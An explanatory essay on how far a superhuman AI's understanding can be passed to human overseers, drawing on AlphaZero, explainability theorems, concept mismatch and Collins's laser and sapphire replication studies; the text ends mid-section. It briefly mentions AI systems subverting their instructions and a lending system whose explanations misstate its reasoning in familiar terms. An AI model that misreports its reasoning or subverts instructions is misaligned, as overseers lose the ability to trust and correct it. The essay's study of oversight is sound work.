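# Limits on transmitting superhuman AI understanding to humans with bounded absorptive capacity

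## The question and the terms it needs

The question is how much of a very capable AI system's understanding can be conveyed to the people who have to oversee it. For example, a strong chess player might have to approve each move of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the game by playing against itself. In one position, most players would capture on h5 with a rook and keep attacking the weakened black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. No other plan keeps White's advantage. But the explanation depends on a slow manoeuvre across the whole board, an idea that is new to the player and that, by the usual principles, seems to let Black escape.

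The player is invented, but the position comes from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in which Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal workings for ideas missing from human games. Chess has had this problem for longer than most fields. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Carter recounts that the World Computer Chess Championship ended in 2024 because its organisers saw no research value in making unbeatable programs stronger. Grandmasters now study computer moves that they cannot always make sense of. Carter expects something similar in science, where AI systems may come to express their findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones.

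An AI system is superhuman at a task if it outperforms the best human experts at that task. The overseer is the person or group who must decide whether to accept, correct or stop what the system does. In explanation-based oversight, the overseer bases that decision on an account of the system's reasons, which either the system gives or researchers extract from it. The question here is whether this can work when the overseer lacks the concepts in the account.

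### Conclusion, grounds and understanding

The system could pass three easily confused things to the overseer. The first is a conclusion, such as "play the queen to c1". The second is a reason to trust that conclusion, such as AlphaZero's record of wins. The third is an understanding of why the move works, sufficient to find a similar move in a new position and to notice a position where it would fail.

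People often act on things they have grounds to trust but don't understand. Millions have taken the diabetes drug metformin over some 70 years, Carter points out, although nobody fully understands how it works. Players trust an engine's move because the engine wins, "not because we understand it", in the words of *The Industrialization of Research* (2026). Mathematicians now have an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The bodies behind the proof-checking program Lean have confirmed it, but Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people can barely read it. Verification means establishing that a result is correct, with or without knowing why.

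Each of these grounds has limits. An engine's record covers a game whose rules never change and in which a loss is obvious. Metformin is supported by a long series of animal studies and clinical trials, all run by humans. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks that every step of a formal proof follows, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the theorem they care about. A bare conclusion provides no grounds at all. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) makes this criticism of institutions that take advice on finance, logistics or infrastructure from systems whose reasoning they cannot examine.

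In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) set four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. They call the knowledge condition "epistemic access". It requires the overseer to know enough about the risk, and about what would reduce it, to do the job, but it doesn't require perfect knowledge.

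How much understanding an overseer needs depends on the decision. Stopping a system takes the least. An overseer can stop it because something looks wrong, or because there are no longer grounds to trust it, without knowing what the right action would have been. Not understanding the system can also be a reason to stop it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises the possibility that an inability to understand a frontier system is itself useful information. But a rule that overseers must understand an action before approving it would block good actions they can't understand, such as the queen move, along with the blunders.

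An overseer can approve a conclusion based on grounds for trusting it, as long as the current case resembles the cases those grounds cover. Judging that resemblance takes some understanding. If a system has been right on a thousand ordinary cases, but its explanation for the next one relies on an unfamiliar idea, the overseer may be unable to tell whether that case is ordinary.

Correction is the hardest. To replace a bad output with a better one, the overseer must know what better looks like, which requires either understanding the matter or having an independent route to the answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where an AI tool flags possible bleeding on head scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The radiologist can do this because radiologists can read scans without the tool. Gaube and colleagues rank three ways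 oversight can succeed by how much they demand: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and relying on it so selectively that human and AI together perform better than either alone. With a superhuman system, even taking over means something different, because the person who steps in is worse at the task than the system normally is.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give human overseers both understanding and control. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and halt it in a safe state. The list does not include understanding why a particular output is right, although "correctly interpret" could be read to cover that.

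### Why an explanation may not get through

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has put into words, formulas or diagrams, such as a bus timetable. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but haven't expressed, or can't express, in any of these forms. The distinction goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

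Riding a bicycle is the standard example of tacit knowledge, and Polanyi's (1966) discussion of it in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* matters for oversight. He wrote out the rule for staying upright, which is to steer into a curve towards the side on which the bicycle is tipping, with a radius proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. The rule is short and explicit, but no one learns to ride from it. Medical students likewise struggle for weeks before they can make out true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Polanyi concluded that tacit and explicit knowledge have no sharp border, because a reader needs tacit skill to use any explicit statement. Someone who learns a driving manual by heart still has to sit at the wheel and connect the text to the pedals.

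His argument is philosophical and rests on examples and a few psychological experiments. It does not measure how much of a given field is tacit. It also does not carry over neatly to machines, because researchers can copy and inspect every number inside AlphaZero but cannot do the same with a cyclist's brain. The harder part of the problem may be people's limited ability to absorb what the machine has learned.

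A prerequisite concept is an idea the reader must already have before a given explanation can make sense. For example, a reader who doesn't know what a percentage is can't follow an explanation of compound interest. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) draw on psychologists who see words as only labels for structures in memory, so a person must have the structures before learning the word. If that is right, defining an unfamiliar term in more words helps only if some of those words connect to something the reader already knows. Cohen and Levinthal also relay a warning that people can acquire knowledge in name but fail to use it because they lack the surrounding context. An overseer's ability to repeat an explanation is therefore weak evidence that they understand it well enough to use it.

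Most of the studies behind this idea show that prior knowledge makes learning easier, not that it is required. In one example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who began with LISP, but the beginners were learning it too. This leaves open whether some ideas are impossible to learn without prior knowledge, however long the teaching goes on.

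Cohen and Levinthal coined the term "absorptive capacity" for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. They argued that it depends largely on prior related knowledge. A beekeeper with ten years' experience gets more from an hour's talk with another beekeeper than a novice would, and can also tell whether the other beekeeper is any good. The ability to recognise value is easy to overlook, but a person who knows too little about a subject may not see that an explanation is worth the effort, or may be impressed by a worthless one. Absorptive capacity is a property of the recipient, unlike prerequisite concepts, which vary with the explanation.

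Cognitive distance is how far the knowledge and concepts of a source differ from those of a recipient. A cardiologist describing a heart murmur to another cardiologist has little distance to cover, and a good deal more when the listener is a plumber. Nooteboom, Vanhaverbeke and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Cognitive Distance and Absorptive Capacity*, turned the idea into a small model of firms that form alliances. Let D be the distance between partners. What a firm can absorb falls with distance, A = a₁ − a₂D, while the novelty of what it hears rises, N = b₁ + b₂D, with all four constants positive. Innovation is the product of the two:

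L = (a₁ − a₂D)(b₁ + b₂D)

The curve is an upside-down U with its peak at D = ½(a₁/a₂ − b₁/b₂). Absorption falls to zero at D = a₁/a₂, so the best partner is always less than halfway to that point. The halfway figure follows from the choice of straight lines and deserves little weight. The contrast with oversight still applies, because a firm can look for a partner at a comfortable distance, while an overseer has to work with the system it is given, whatever the distance.

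### What the machine knows and what people know

Schut and colleagues use two sets, H for the concepts and knowledge humans have and the abilities these support, and M for the same things in the machine. M∩H is what both know, H−M is what only humans know, and M−H is what only the machine knows. They illustrate M−H with move 37 of the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised both Lee and the commentators. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant. For example, someone who has the concept of a beak can pick out the beaks on birds.

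The notation doesn't specify whose knowledge H is. If H means everything that any human knows, then many of the ideas that baffle a particular overseer lie in the overlap between M and H, and the remedy is a better-trained overseer or help from a specialist. No specialist can help with an idea in M−H, because no human knows it. The sets also change over time. Schut and colleagues, for example, taught AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters in order to enlarge H.

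What people need in order to understand a machine that outperforms them depends on why it does so. It may compute more. A game-playing program can win by examining many more lines of play than a person could, even if no step would seem strange to a club player. The overseer then lacks time, and perhaps a summary. The machine may instead combine known ideas in ways nobody had tried, so the explanation has to convey how familiar pieces fit together. Or it may use concepts people do not have. A doctor who had never heard of microorganisms would be in this position if told to wash their hands because of germs. Only in this third case does the recipient clearly need a new concept before the explanation can help.

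Schut and colleagues set raw computation aside and count the other two sources as superhuman knowledge. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it blurs a distinction that matters for oversight. They report that the ideas they found in AlphaZero often combine and apply existing chess concepts in ways that break with human principles, so some of the best-documented material in M−H may be recombination. The distinction is not sharp in any case, because a useful combination tends to get a name and become a concept. Performance alone doesn't show which source is at work either, because the same winning move could come from search or from an idea.

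*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that if developers required a system to reason in human terms, it would lose any advantage that comes from operations humans cannot perform. This objection is strong for the third source but much weaker for the first, where the reasoning is already in human terms and the only problem is that there is too much of it.

### The oversight gap

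Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the oversight gap as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. They were writing about AI research and development, much of which companies are handing over to AI, but the idea fits any superhuman system. They use "oversight" to mean both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. The capacity for oversight is separate from the oversight a process gets, because a company may employ people who can review the work but not have them do it, whether to save money or through neglect.

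The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved can widen in two ways. Automated researchers produce more code and experiments per hour to review, which increases the oversight needed. Their results may also rest on novel mathematics that people find harder to follow, which reduces the oversight reviewers can achieve. Other factors can narrow the gap. More capable systems may make fewer errors, they leave extensive logs, and AI tools can take over part of the monitoring. An explanation that reviewers understand raises the oversight achieved. A mechanical proof check reduces how much the overseer has to understand, so it helps even when no explanation does. The two quantities have no common unit, so one can't literally be subtracted from the other. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the gap through proxies, such as how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems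 subvert their instructions.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that oversight stops working when the cognitive gap between an AI system and the body overseeing it grows too wide. The body can then no longer evaluate the system independently, and both accountability and legitimacy fail. The paper does not treat this point as a sharp threshold. Where it lies is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from people who were not overseeing a superhuman system.

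Theoretical arguments can prove that some transfer is impossible or resource-intensive under stated assumptions, but not that a real overseer meets those assumptions. Case studies of laboratories show what written instructions leave out, though the scientists in them shared most of their training and so rarely lacked each other's basic concepts. Studies of firms offer large samples, but they measure knowledge through proxies such as research spending and patents, and they track innovation or cost rather than the comprehension an overseer would care about. Teaching experiments come closest to the question because they test whether people learn a machine's idea, although they have few participants and are confined to fields where someone can score the answers. Go and mathematics show what whole communities have done with superhuman results, without a control group to separate learning from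 imitation. Trials of AI explanations measure people's decisions under controlled conditions, mostly on tasks the participants could have attempted unaided. The record of lost knowledge and skill shows that understanding can disappear while the documents survive, but it does not show whether people can gain an understanding that no human ever had.

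## Theoretical arguments about what can be explained to whom

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Roman Yampolskiy (2019) argues against relying on a machine's explanations. He defines unexplainability to mean that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that for some decisions, no human can completely understand any completely accurate explanation. If he is right, an overseer who reads explanations will sometimes get one that is inaccurate or that they can't fully understand.

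### Full accounts and short ones

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a mortgage application after weighing a hundred facts about the applicant. A full explanation would list all hundred facts and every weight in the neural network, which would be no use to the applicant. A short explanation would name the one or two facts that counted most, but it would omit the rest, and without those the decision might have been different.

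Yampolskiy generalizes this example with a counting argument. There are eight strings of three binary digits, but only seven shorter strings (four of length two, two of length one, and the empty string), so no method can give each of the eight its own shorter code. The same holds at any length. He then represents a decision, together with the data and model behind it, as a number. If an explanation is a compressed version of that number, some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

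The counting argument correctly shows that some strings cannot be compressed, but applying that result to a mortgage decision is an assumption. An explanation also does not have to be a compressed copy of the model. Yampolskiy himself mentions a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. That explanation is completely accurate and contains none of the program's weights. It shows why the move is right but not how the program found it, so a person could use it to approve the move but not to predict the program's next mistake.

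Yampolskiy also maps decisions onto mathematical conjectures and explanations onto proofs. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation. He concedes that the mapping need not preserve what a decision is about. A bigger problem is that a program reaches its decision in a finite number of steps, and the list of those steps proves that this program, given this input, produces this output. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proofs of such statements. If the list is far too long to read, the obstacle is again length.

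He gives less support for the claim that some ideas exceed every human mind. He notes that universities select students by test scores and that nobody has scored an IQ of 250, so a concept requiring a higher score would be beyond everyone. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and he doesn't show that any concept requires a particular score. He also compares people to simple automata, which cannot recognise some languages that more powerful machines can, but grants that people and superintelligent machines may belong to the same class "given infinite time".

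Later work puts the conflict between accuracy and length on firmer ground. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot combine a complex environment, good performance, a short explanation and complete faithfulness. They define "completely faithful" strictly: from the explanation and a fixed set of rules for reading it, a computer must be able to work out the probability of every possible output to any precision. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a given answer from the input, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Leaving out small terms, the result is:

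surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer

Surprise here is −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the system assigns to the right answer y on input x, so a good system has low surprise.

The inequality holds because anyone with a fully faithful explanation can rebuild the system's probabilities, and then needs only a short code to pick out the right answer. The explanation and the code together describe the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of its shortest description. If that description takes 1,000 symbols and the surprise is 200, the explanation needs roughly 800.

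This constrains oversight less than it seems to, because a yes or no has a very short description. The inequality therefore rules out very little for a single mortgage decision or chess move, but it matters for long outputs, such as essays and images. It also doesn't account for how long a reader would take to use the explanation. For example, the rules of chess plus an instruction to search every continuation to the end of the game make a very short, complete and faithful description of perfect play, but nobody could play from it. Suzuki and Wang leave running time to later work. They also leave open explanations that are only partly faithful, and recommend that researchers aim for those.

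In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) proves a result that also covers short outputs. Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the system, and shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the system must give a different answer on at least one input. This is close to true by definition, since an explanation that agreed everywhere would be a shorter program for the same system. One mismatch among billions of inputs may not matter. Rao also argues that explanations limited to one region of inputs can be far simpler than explanations of the whole system. An overseer deciding one case needs an explanation that holds for that case and others like it, but the theorem doesn't help the overseer tell whether the explanation and the system disagree on that case.

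*On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) argues that understanding a move means breaking it into a chain of steps, each simple enough for a human. Where no such chain exists, people can check that the move succeeded but can't follow why. The paper uses AlphaGo's move 37 as an example but doesn't show that the move lacks such a chain. Chess endgame databases, which record the best move in every position with only a few pieces left, are a better candidate. Programs filled them by exhaustive search, and some of the wins follow no plan that players can name. Small steps also don't guarantee understanding. A Lean proof consists entirely of small steps, but Landymore reported that people can barely read the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

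### Explanation as a search

An explanation can also fail when the recipient has the knowledge needed to follow it. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explainer and a recipient who each hold a network of ideas, with links between ideas that fit together. To convey a target idea that the recipient lacks, the explainer must find an idea they both hold and lead the recipient along the links from there to the target. Neither can see the other's network, so the explainer tries one idea after another.

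Truong and colleagues make almost everything else easy. Both parties are honest and want the explanation to work, no knowledge is tacit, every message arrives intact, and the recipient accepts any chain of links, however long. Every idea in the explainer's network links to every other, so any shared idea will do. If the explainer holds N_R ideas, including the target, and shares N_K of them with the recipient, the average number of tries is:

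E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

In a small example adapted from one of theirs, a system has to explain to a doctor how a random forest works. A random forest is a program that reaches a diagnosis by combining the votes of many decision trees. The system has ten ideas, consisting of the target and nine possible starting points. The doctor knows two of the nine, say second opinions and triage charts. The system will need 10/3 tries on average to find one of these. If the doctor has time for only two tries, the chance that both miss is 7/9 × 6/8, or 58%. With time for three, the chance that all miss is still 42%.

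The doctor may also be right to stop before time runs out, because every try takes time and every failure suggests that the two share less than hoped. Suppose the doctor doesn't know how many of the nine ideas they share, and treats every number from zero to nine as equally likely. The chance that the next idea works is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. If understanding is worth ten minutes of the doctor's time and each try takes three, the expected benefit of a try falls from 5 minutes to 3.3 and then to 2.5. The doctor should therefore give up after two failures, even though two of the seven remaining ideas would have worked. A doctor who was confident of sharing several ideas should keep going longer.

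A more knowledgeable machine can need more tries to find a starting point the doctor knows. If it has 99 starting points and the doctor still knows only two, the average rises to 33 tries, and the first two tries both fail 96% of the time. But if the doctor knows 22 of the 99, the same share as before, the average is only 4.3. So the effect depends on whether the knowledge they share grows with the machine's knowledge.

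Truong and colleagues conclude that people will often have to trust AI systems instead of understanding them. They consider trust a poor substitute because someone who accepts an answer on trust can't adapt it or apply it independently, and because a fluent but false explanation can also win trust. But "inevitable" is too strong for what they show, because in their model the search always succeeds if the parties share at least one idea and keep going long enough. A competent teacher also wouldn't pick starting points at random. The doctor can tell the system what they already know, and a system that had explained random forests to a thousand doctors would probably start from the idea of second opinions.

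In other ways the model overstates what can be explained. Real explanations often need several particular prerequisite concepts at once, but in the model any single shared idea is enough. The model also leaves out an effect included in the inverted-U account of Nooteboom and colleagues, where the recipient can absorb less as the distance between the parties grows. Finally, it assumes that both parties understand a shared idea in the same way.

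### When the nearest human concept is the wrong one

In 2017 OpenAI gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a single unit in a neural network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that the name is misleading. The unit roughly matches human judgements of sentiment on one set of test sentences, but it probably differs from them in systematic ways nobody has worked out. A familiar word makes those differences easy to miss, especially because researchers tend to look for human-like ideas in machines.

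*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that a system may express its reasoning in the closest human concepts and so misstate it. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Suppose a lending system relies on a pattern in how applicants' spending changes over the year, and reports it as "unstable income". On most applications, the pattern and unstable income lead to the same decision. The loan officer checks a few of these, finds that the incomes are unstable, and starts to trust the explanations. On the remaining applications, the stated reason is wrong. Those are also the only cases where the pattern could improve on the officer's judgement, because on the others, looking at income stability would have worked just as well.

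An overseer who can't follow an explanation usually knows it, but one whose concept doesn't match the AI's follows the explanation easily and has no reason to ask for another.

A missing concept can leave traces, though. *Concept frustration* (Parisini and Banerji, 2026) studies cases where an unrecognised concept makes the relations between known concepts contradictory. For example, higher income might go with reliable repayment among salaried loan applicants but with unreliable repayment among seasonal workers. A loan officer who had no concept of seasonal work would see the relation reverse for no apparent reason. Parisini and Banerji report detecting such contradictions inside large general-purpose AI models. When they added the missing concept to a model designed to be interpretable, its internal organisation changed in a way that brought human and machine reasoning closer together.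 Detecting a contradiction helps to show that a concept is missing, but someone still has to work out what the concept is.

It is unclear how often human and machine concepts are mismatched. Hewitt and colleagues assume that humans and machines conceptualise the world differently. They reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts, and expect the gap to widen as systems outperform people. They propose coining new words, though they accept that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept at tedious length, much as people could discuss houses without the word "house".

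If a long description is always possible, a mismatch between machine and human concepts makes explanation harder but not impossible. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for machine concepts that people cannot effectively translate into their own. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems, depends on the assumption that few or none of these concepts are vital to how the systems behave. The paper presents this assumption as a conjecture.

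### The case that human understanding is open-ended

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, the physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that no concept is beyond human understanding. He reasons that all thinking is computation, that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can carry out the computations of any other, and that the human brain is such a computer. He concludes that people can think anything an artificial general intelligence can, subject only to limits of speed and memory, and that technology can equalise both.

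The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that some aspects of reality may be as incomprehensible to humans as quantum theory is to chimpanzees. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, David Deutsch replies that any special hardware needed to understand such ideas would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job for a person who lacked it.

Given enough memory, one universal computer can emulate another. This is a theorem, whereas the claim that thinking is computation is a common assumption. The argument from universality is weakest where it moves from carrying out a computation to understanding it. A patient child who can follow rules for manipulating symbols could correctly work through a program that proves a theorem without knowing what the theorem was about. Universality therefore guarantees that a person with enough paper can run the machine's program,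 but not that they will understand the idea behind it.

To extend his argument to understanding, Deutsch must also claim that people can absorb any explanation, given the right prior learning. He acknowledges in the interview that no experiment could refute his view that all interesting problems are soluble. He defends it by arguing that every barrier proposed so far has been a bad explanation.

Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection designed humans to reproduce, not to understand black holes. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) answers this kind of argument by imagining extraterrestrial anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. They might have concluded that creatures adapted to slow, medium-sized objects would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has barely changed since,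 yet people came to understand curved space-time by developing mathematics and instruments and by pooling what they knew. This shows that arguments from biology can badly underestimate people, but not that people will overcome every future obstacle.

Boudry and colleagues distinguish having a correct theory from grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate the properties of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, but they probably cannot picture one. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics and still find it hard to make sense of. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, had used a similar distinction to argue against the philosopher Colin McGinn, who thinks humans can never explain how the brain produces the mind.

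The distinction matters for oversight because people can use a correct theory to calculate and check, but often need intuition as well to notice an error. According to Boudry and colleagues, a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, whereas an expert can often sense that a conclusion is wrong before working it out. Physicists develop that sense through long exposure, so they could not yet have it for an idea that a machine had just produced.

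### "In principle" and the overseer's deadline

Limits of speed and memory, which Deutsch sets aside, are most of the problem for a person overseeing an AI. A small language model with a billion weights needs roughly a billion multiplications to produce one word. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would take almost 32 years to do them.

Learning an idea is usually far quicker than emulating the machine that had it, but Deutsch's own examples show that something people can learn in principle may still take a lot of work to learn. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he mentions a man who would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he doesn't want it enough to go through the process. Nothing in the man's brain prevents him from learning it, but he is still no help to a hospital that needs an interpreter this afternoon. Deutsch also says that someone from a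 pre-Enlightenment culture would have to learn much more than a language before quantum computing made sense. An overseer may likewise need years of preparation to understand an explanation that takes ten minutes to read.

Some decisions can be delayed to give people time to understand an explanation. A regulator can delay a licence for a year while its staff study, but a surgeon halfway through an operation can't wait. Dividing the work also helps. Boudry and colleagues point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the scientific community does. An oversight team could divide an explanation among its members in the same way, provided someone can put the parts together before the decision is due.

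Only one of the limits in these arguments is both proved and absolute: a complete description of a system can't be shorter than the shortest complete description. This limit isn't specific to humans, since it applies to every reader, including other AI systems, no matter how much time they have. It also leaves room for accurate explanations of single cases. An alien concept would be an absolute limit on humans, but none of these arguments shows that one exists. As Boudry and colleagues argue, that would require showing that no combination of tools, including future ones, could bring people any closer to it. It is also hard to show that no alien concepts exist, since people can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

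Explanation is limited partly by the time people need to read a long account, find common ground or learn prerequisite concepts. Better training and teaching reduce that time, while AI systems that know more and make more decisions per day can increase it. An idea that takes six months to learn is as inaccessible to a reviewer with ten minutes as an alien concept would be, but the reviewer's employer can pay for the six months of study in advance or postpone the decision. Neither helps much when a familiar word is used for an AI concept it doesn't fit, unless someone first suspects that the word is wrong.

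## Case studies of laboratories: what instructions omit and visits supply

Physicists who try to copy another laboratory's apparatus usually have the prerequisite concepts and can spend months on an explanation. If they still can't copy it from written instructions, they must be missing something else. The sociologist Harry Collins studied two such failures, one involving a laser and the other a measurement on sapphire crystals.

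### Building a laser from a journal article

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser that it had kept secret for two years. The transversely excited atmospheric-pressure laser, or TEA laser, ran at a much higher gas pressure than earlier designs. At high pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The laboratory prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

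Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, by asking each one to name others. A questionnaire to every physics department in the country, a check of grant applications and a citation search turned up no more. He interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories involved in passing on the technique. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or didn't. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the beam from a working one could make the laboratory wall smoke.

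Several people he spoke to had tried to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser, and often needed to do so more than once. Two attempts to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser also failed.

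The Physics Today interview describes a detail that the articles did not convey. In the laser, a lead connects a large, heavy capacitor, which stores charge, to the top electrode. A circuit diagram shows this connection but not how far apart the two parts should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, which slows the rise of the current, and the laser depended on very short pulses. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode, and would have built one too, whether or not they knew what it was for.

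That story comes from an interview some 50 years after the fieldwork. The 1974 paper doesn't include it but has a similar one about a transformer. Everyone thought the transformer's inductance was unimportant until an experienced Canadian scientist saw that another laboratory's success depended on it.

The written sources failed partly because scientists left things out on purpose. Collins found that they published the early articles mainly to claim priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". So the fact that everyone who relied on text failed doesn't show that a complete text was impossible. A later article included scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the tools. When Collins wrote, an American laboratory was trying to build from it, though it had begun by telephoning the scientists who wrote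 the article to check the tolerances.

The cases where nobody seems to have been hiding anything are better evidence. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up. A scientist who had helped develop the laser had four mutually contradictory theories of how it worked. Instructions could also include unnecessary requirements. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. Another laboratory found this impossibly difficult and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked perfectly well. An AI system that finds a method by trial and error could likewise produce an explanation that omits a necessary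 condition and includes an unnecessary one.

### The sapphire measurement

The quality factor, or Q, of a material measures how slowly its vibrations die away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Physicists wanted a high-Q material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and for about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the measurement. Nobody outside Moscow got above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the Russian figure, until the summer of 1999, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001).

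The experimenter hangs a crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to track how the ringing fades. Energy leaks away through the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and every leak lowers the reading.

In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov returned a year later, and in mid-June 1999, after 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, the group measured a Q of over 10⁸. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

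Checkhov pumped air out of the chamber for half as long as the Glasgow group, which had been spending two and a half hours on this before each run, because a rougher vacuum was good enough until the final measurement. He kept the thread as short as possible instead of using long threads like those in a full-scale detector. A short thread was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He also used fine, greased Chinese silk in place of the group's steel piano wire.

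The Russians' book had a diagram with a very short thread, but readers could easily take that for a simplified drawing. The Russians also wrote that grease was important and suggested pork fat, but they didn't specify how much to use. The crystal wobbled if there was too much, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group found by trial and error that only some people had the right skin for this, and their notebooks record a switch from "George-grease back to Fred-grease".

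They also learned how long to keep trying. They had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Checkhov would go on for days, making tiny changes. Collins proposes that scientific papers should state how hard a result was to get, by giving the number of months and runs it took the first time and the number it takes now. An AI system's explanation could similarly state how long earlier readers needed to understand it. The doctor in Truong and colleagues' model gives up after two failed explanations because each failure makes success look less likely. A doctor who knew that most people fail five times before succeeding would have less reason to stop.

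The visits clearly helped Glasgow, but they may not have been essential. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire.

### Trusting a result before reproducing it

The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian figure for about a year before they could reproduce it. A few days in Moscow had convinced them, although they saw no high-Q measurement there. Checkhov had left them a piece of sapphire that was supposed to have a high Q, but in three weeks of work, with 20 different suspensions, they never got above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and told them that this piece wasn't as good as he had said. They still believed the Russian figure, and their leader did not doubt Checkhov, although his explanation sounds like an excuse to an outsider.

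Some of the reasons for this trust could apply to an AI system. At the apparatus, Checkhov would suggest a small change and the readings would improve, or he would warn the group that another change would make things worse, and it would. An overseer can test an AI system in the same way, by asking for small predictions that they can check themselves. This gives the overseer a track record on matters close to the claim in question, without having to understand the system's reasons.

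Many mistakes can make Q look too low, but very few can make it look too high, so an honest error was unlikely to explain Moscow's figure. But cheating would have been very easy, for example by recording a false timescale, so the Glasgow group had to judge whether the Russians were honest. They based that judgment on the Russians' care and patience, and on a feeling that the two groups thought the same way.

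These signs are much less informative about an AI. Careful work takes a person effort, and people have a lifetime's practice in recognising it in others. A language model can write in a careful, patient tone whether or not its work was careful. Feeling that the system thinks the same way could mislead people if it has put an unfamiliar idea into familiar words, as the lending system did when it reported "unstable income".

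Collins argues that repeating a result builds trust, and that trust also helps people repeat a result because it keeps them trying through a long series of failures. An overseer who trusts an AI system may likewise persist with a difficult explanation. But trust would also have kept the Glasgow group working if the result had been false, and one success is little evidence of how often such trust is justified. The group could also wait until it had made its own measurement, whereas an overseer who has to approve an action today may have only trust to rely on.

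### Five kinds of tacit knowledge, with an AI as the source

Collins divides the tacit knowledge that scientists can pass on in person into five kinds, which raise different problems when the source is an AI system.

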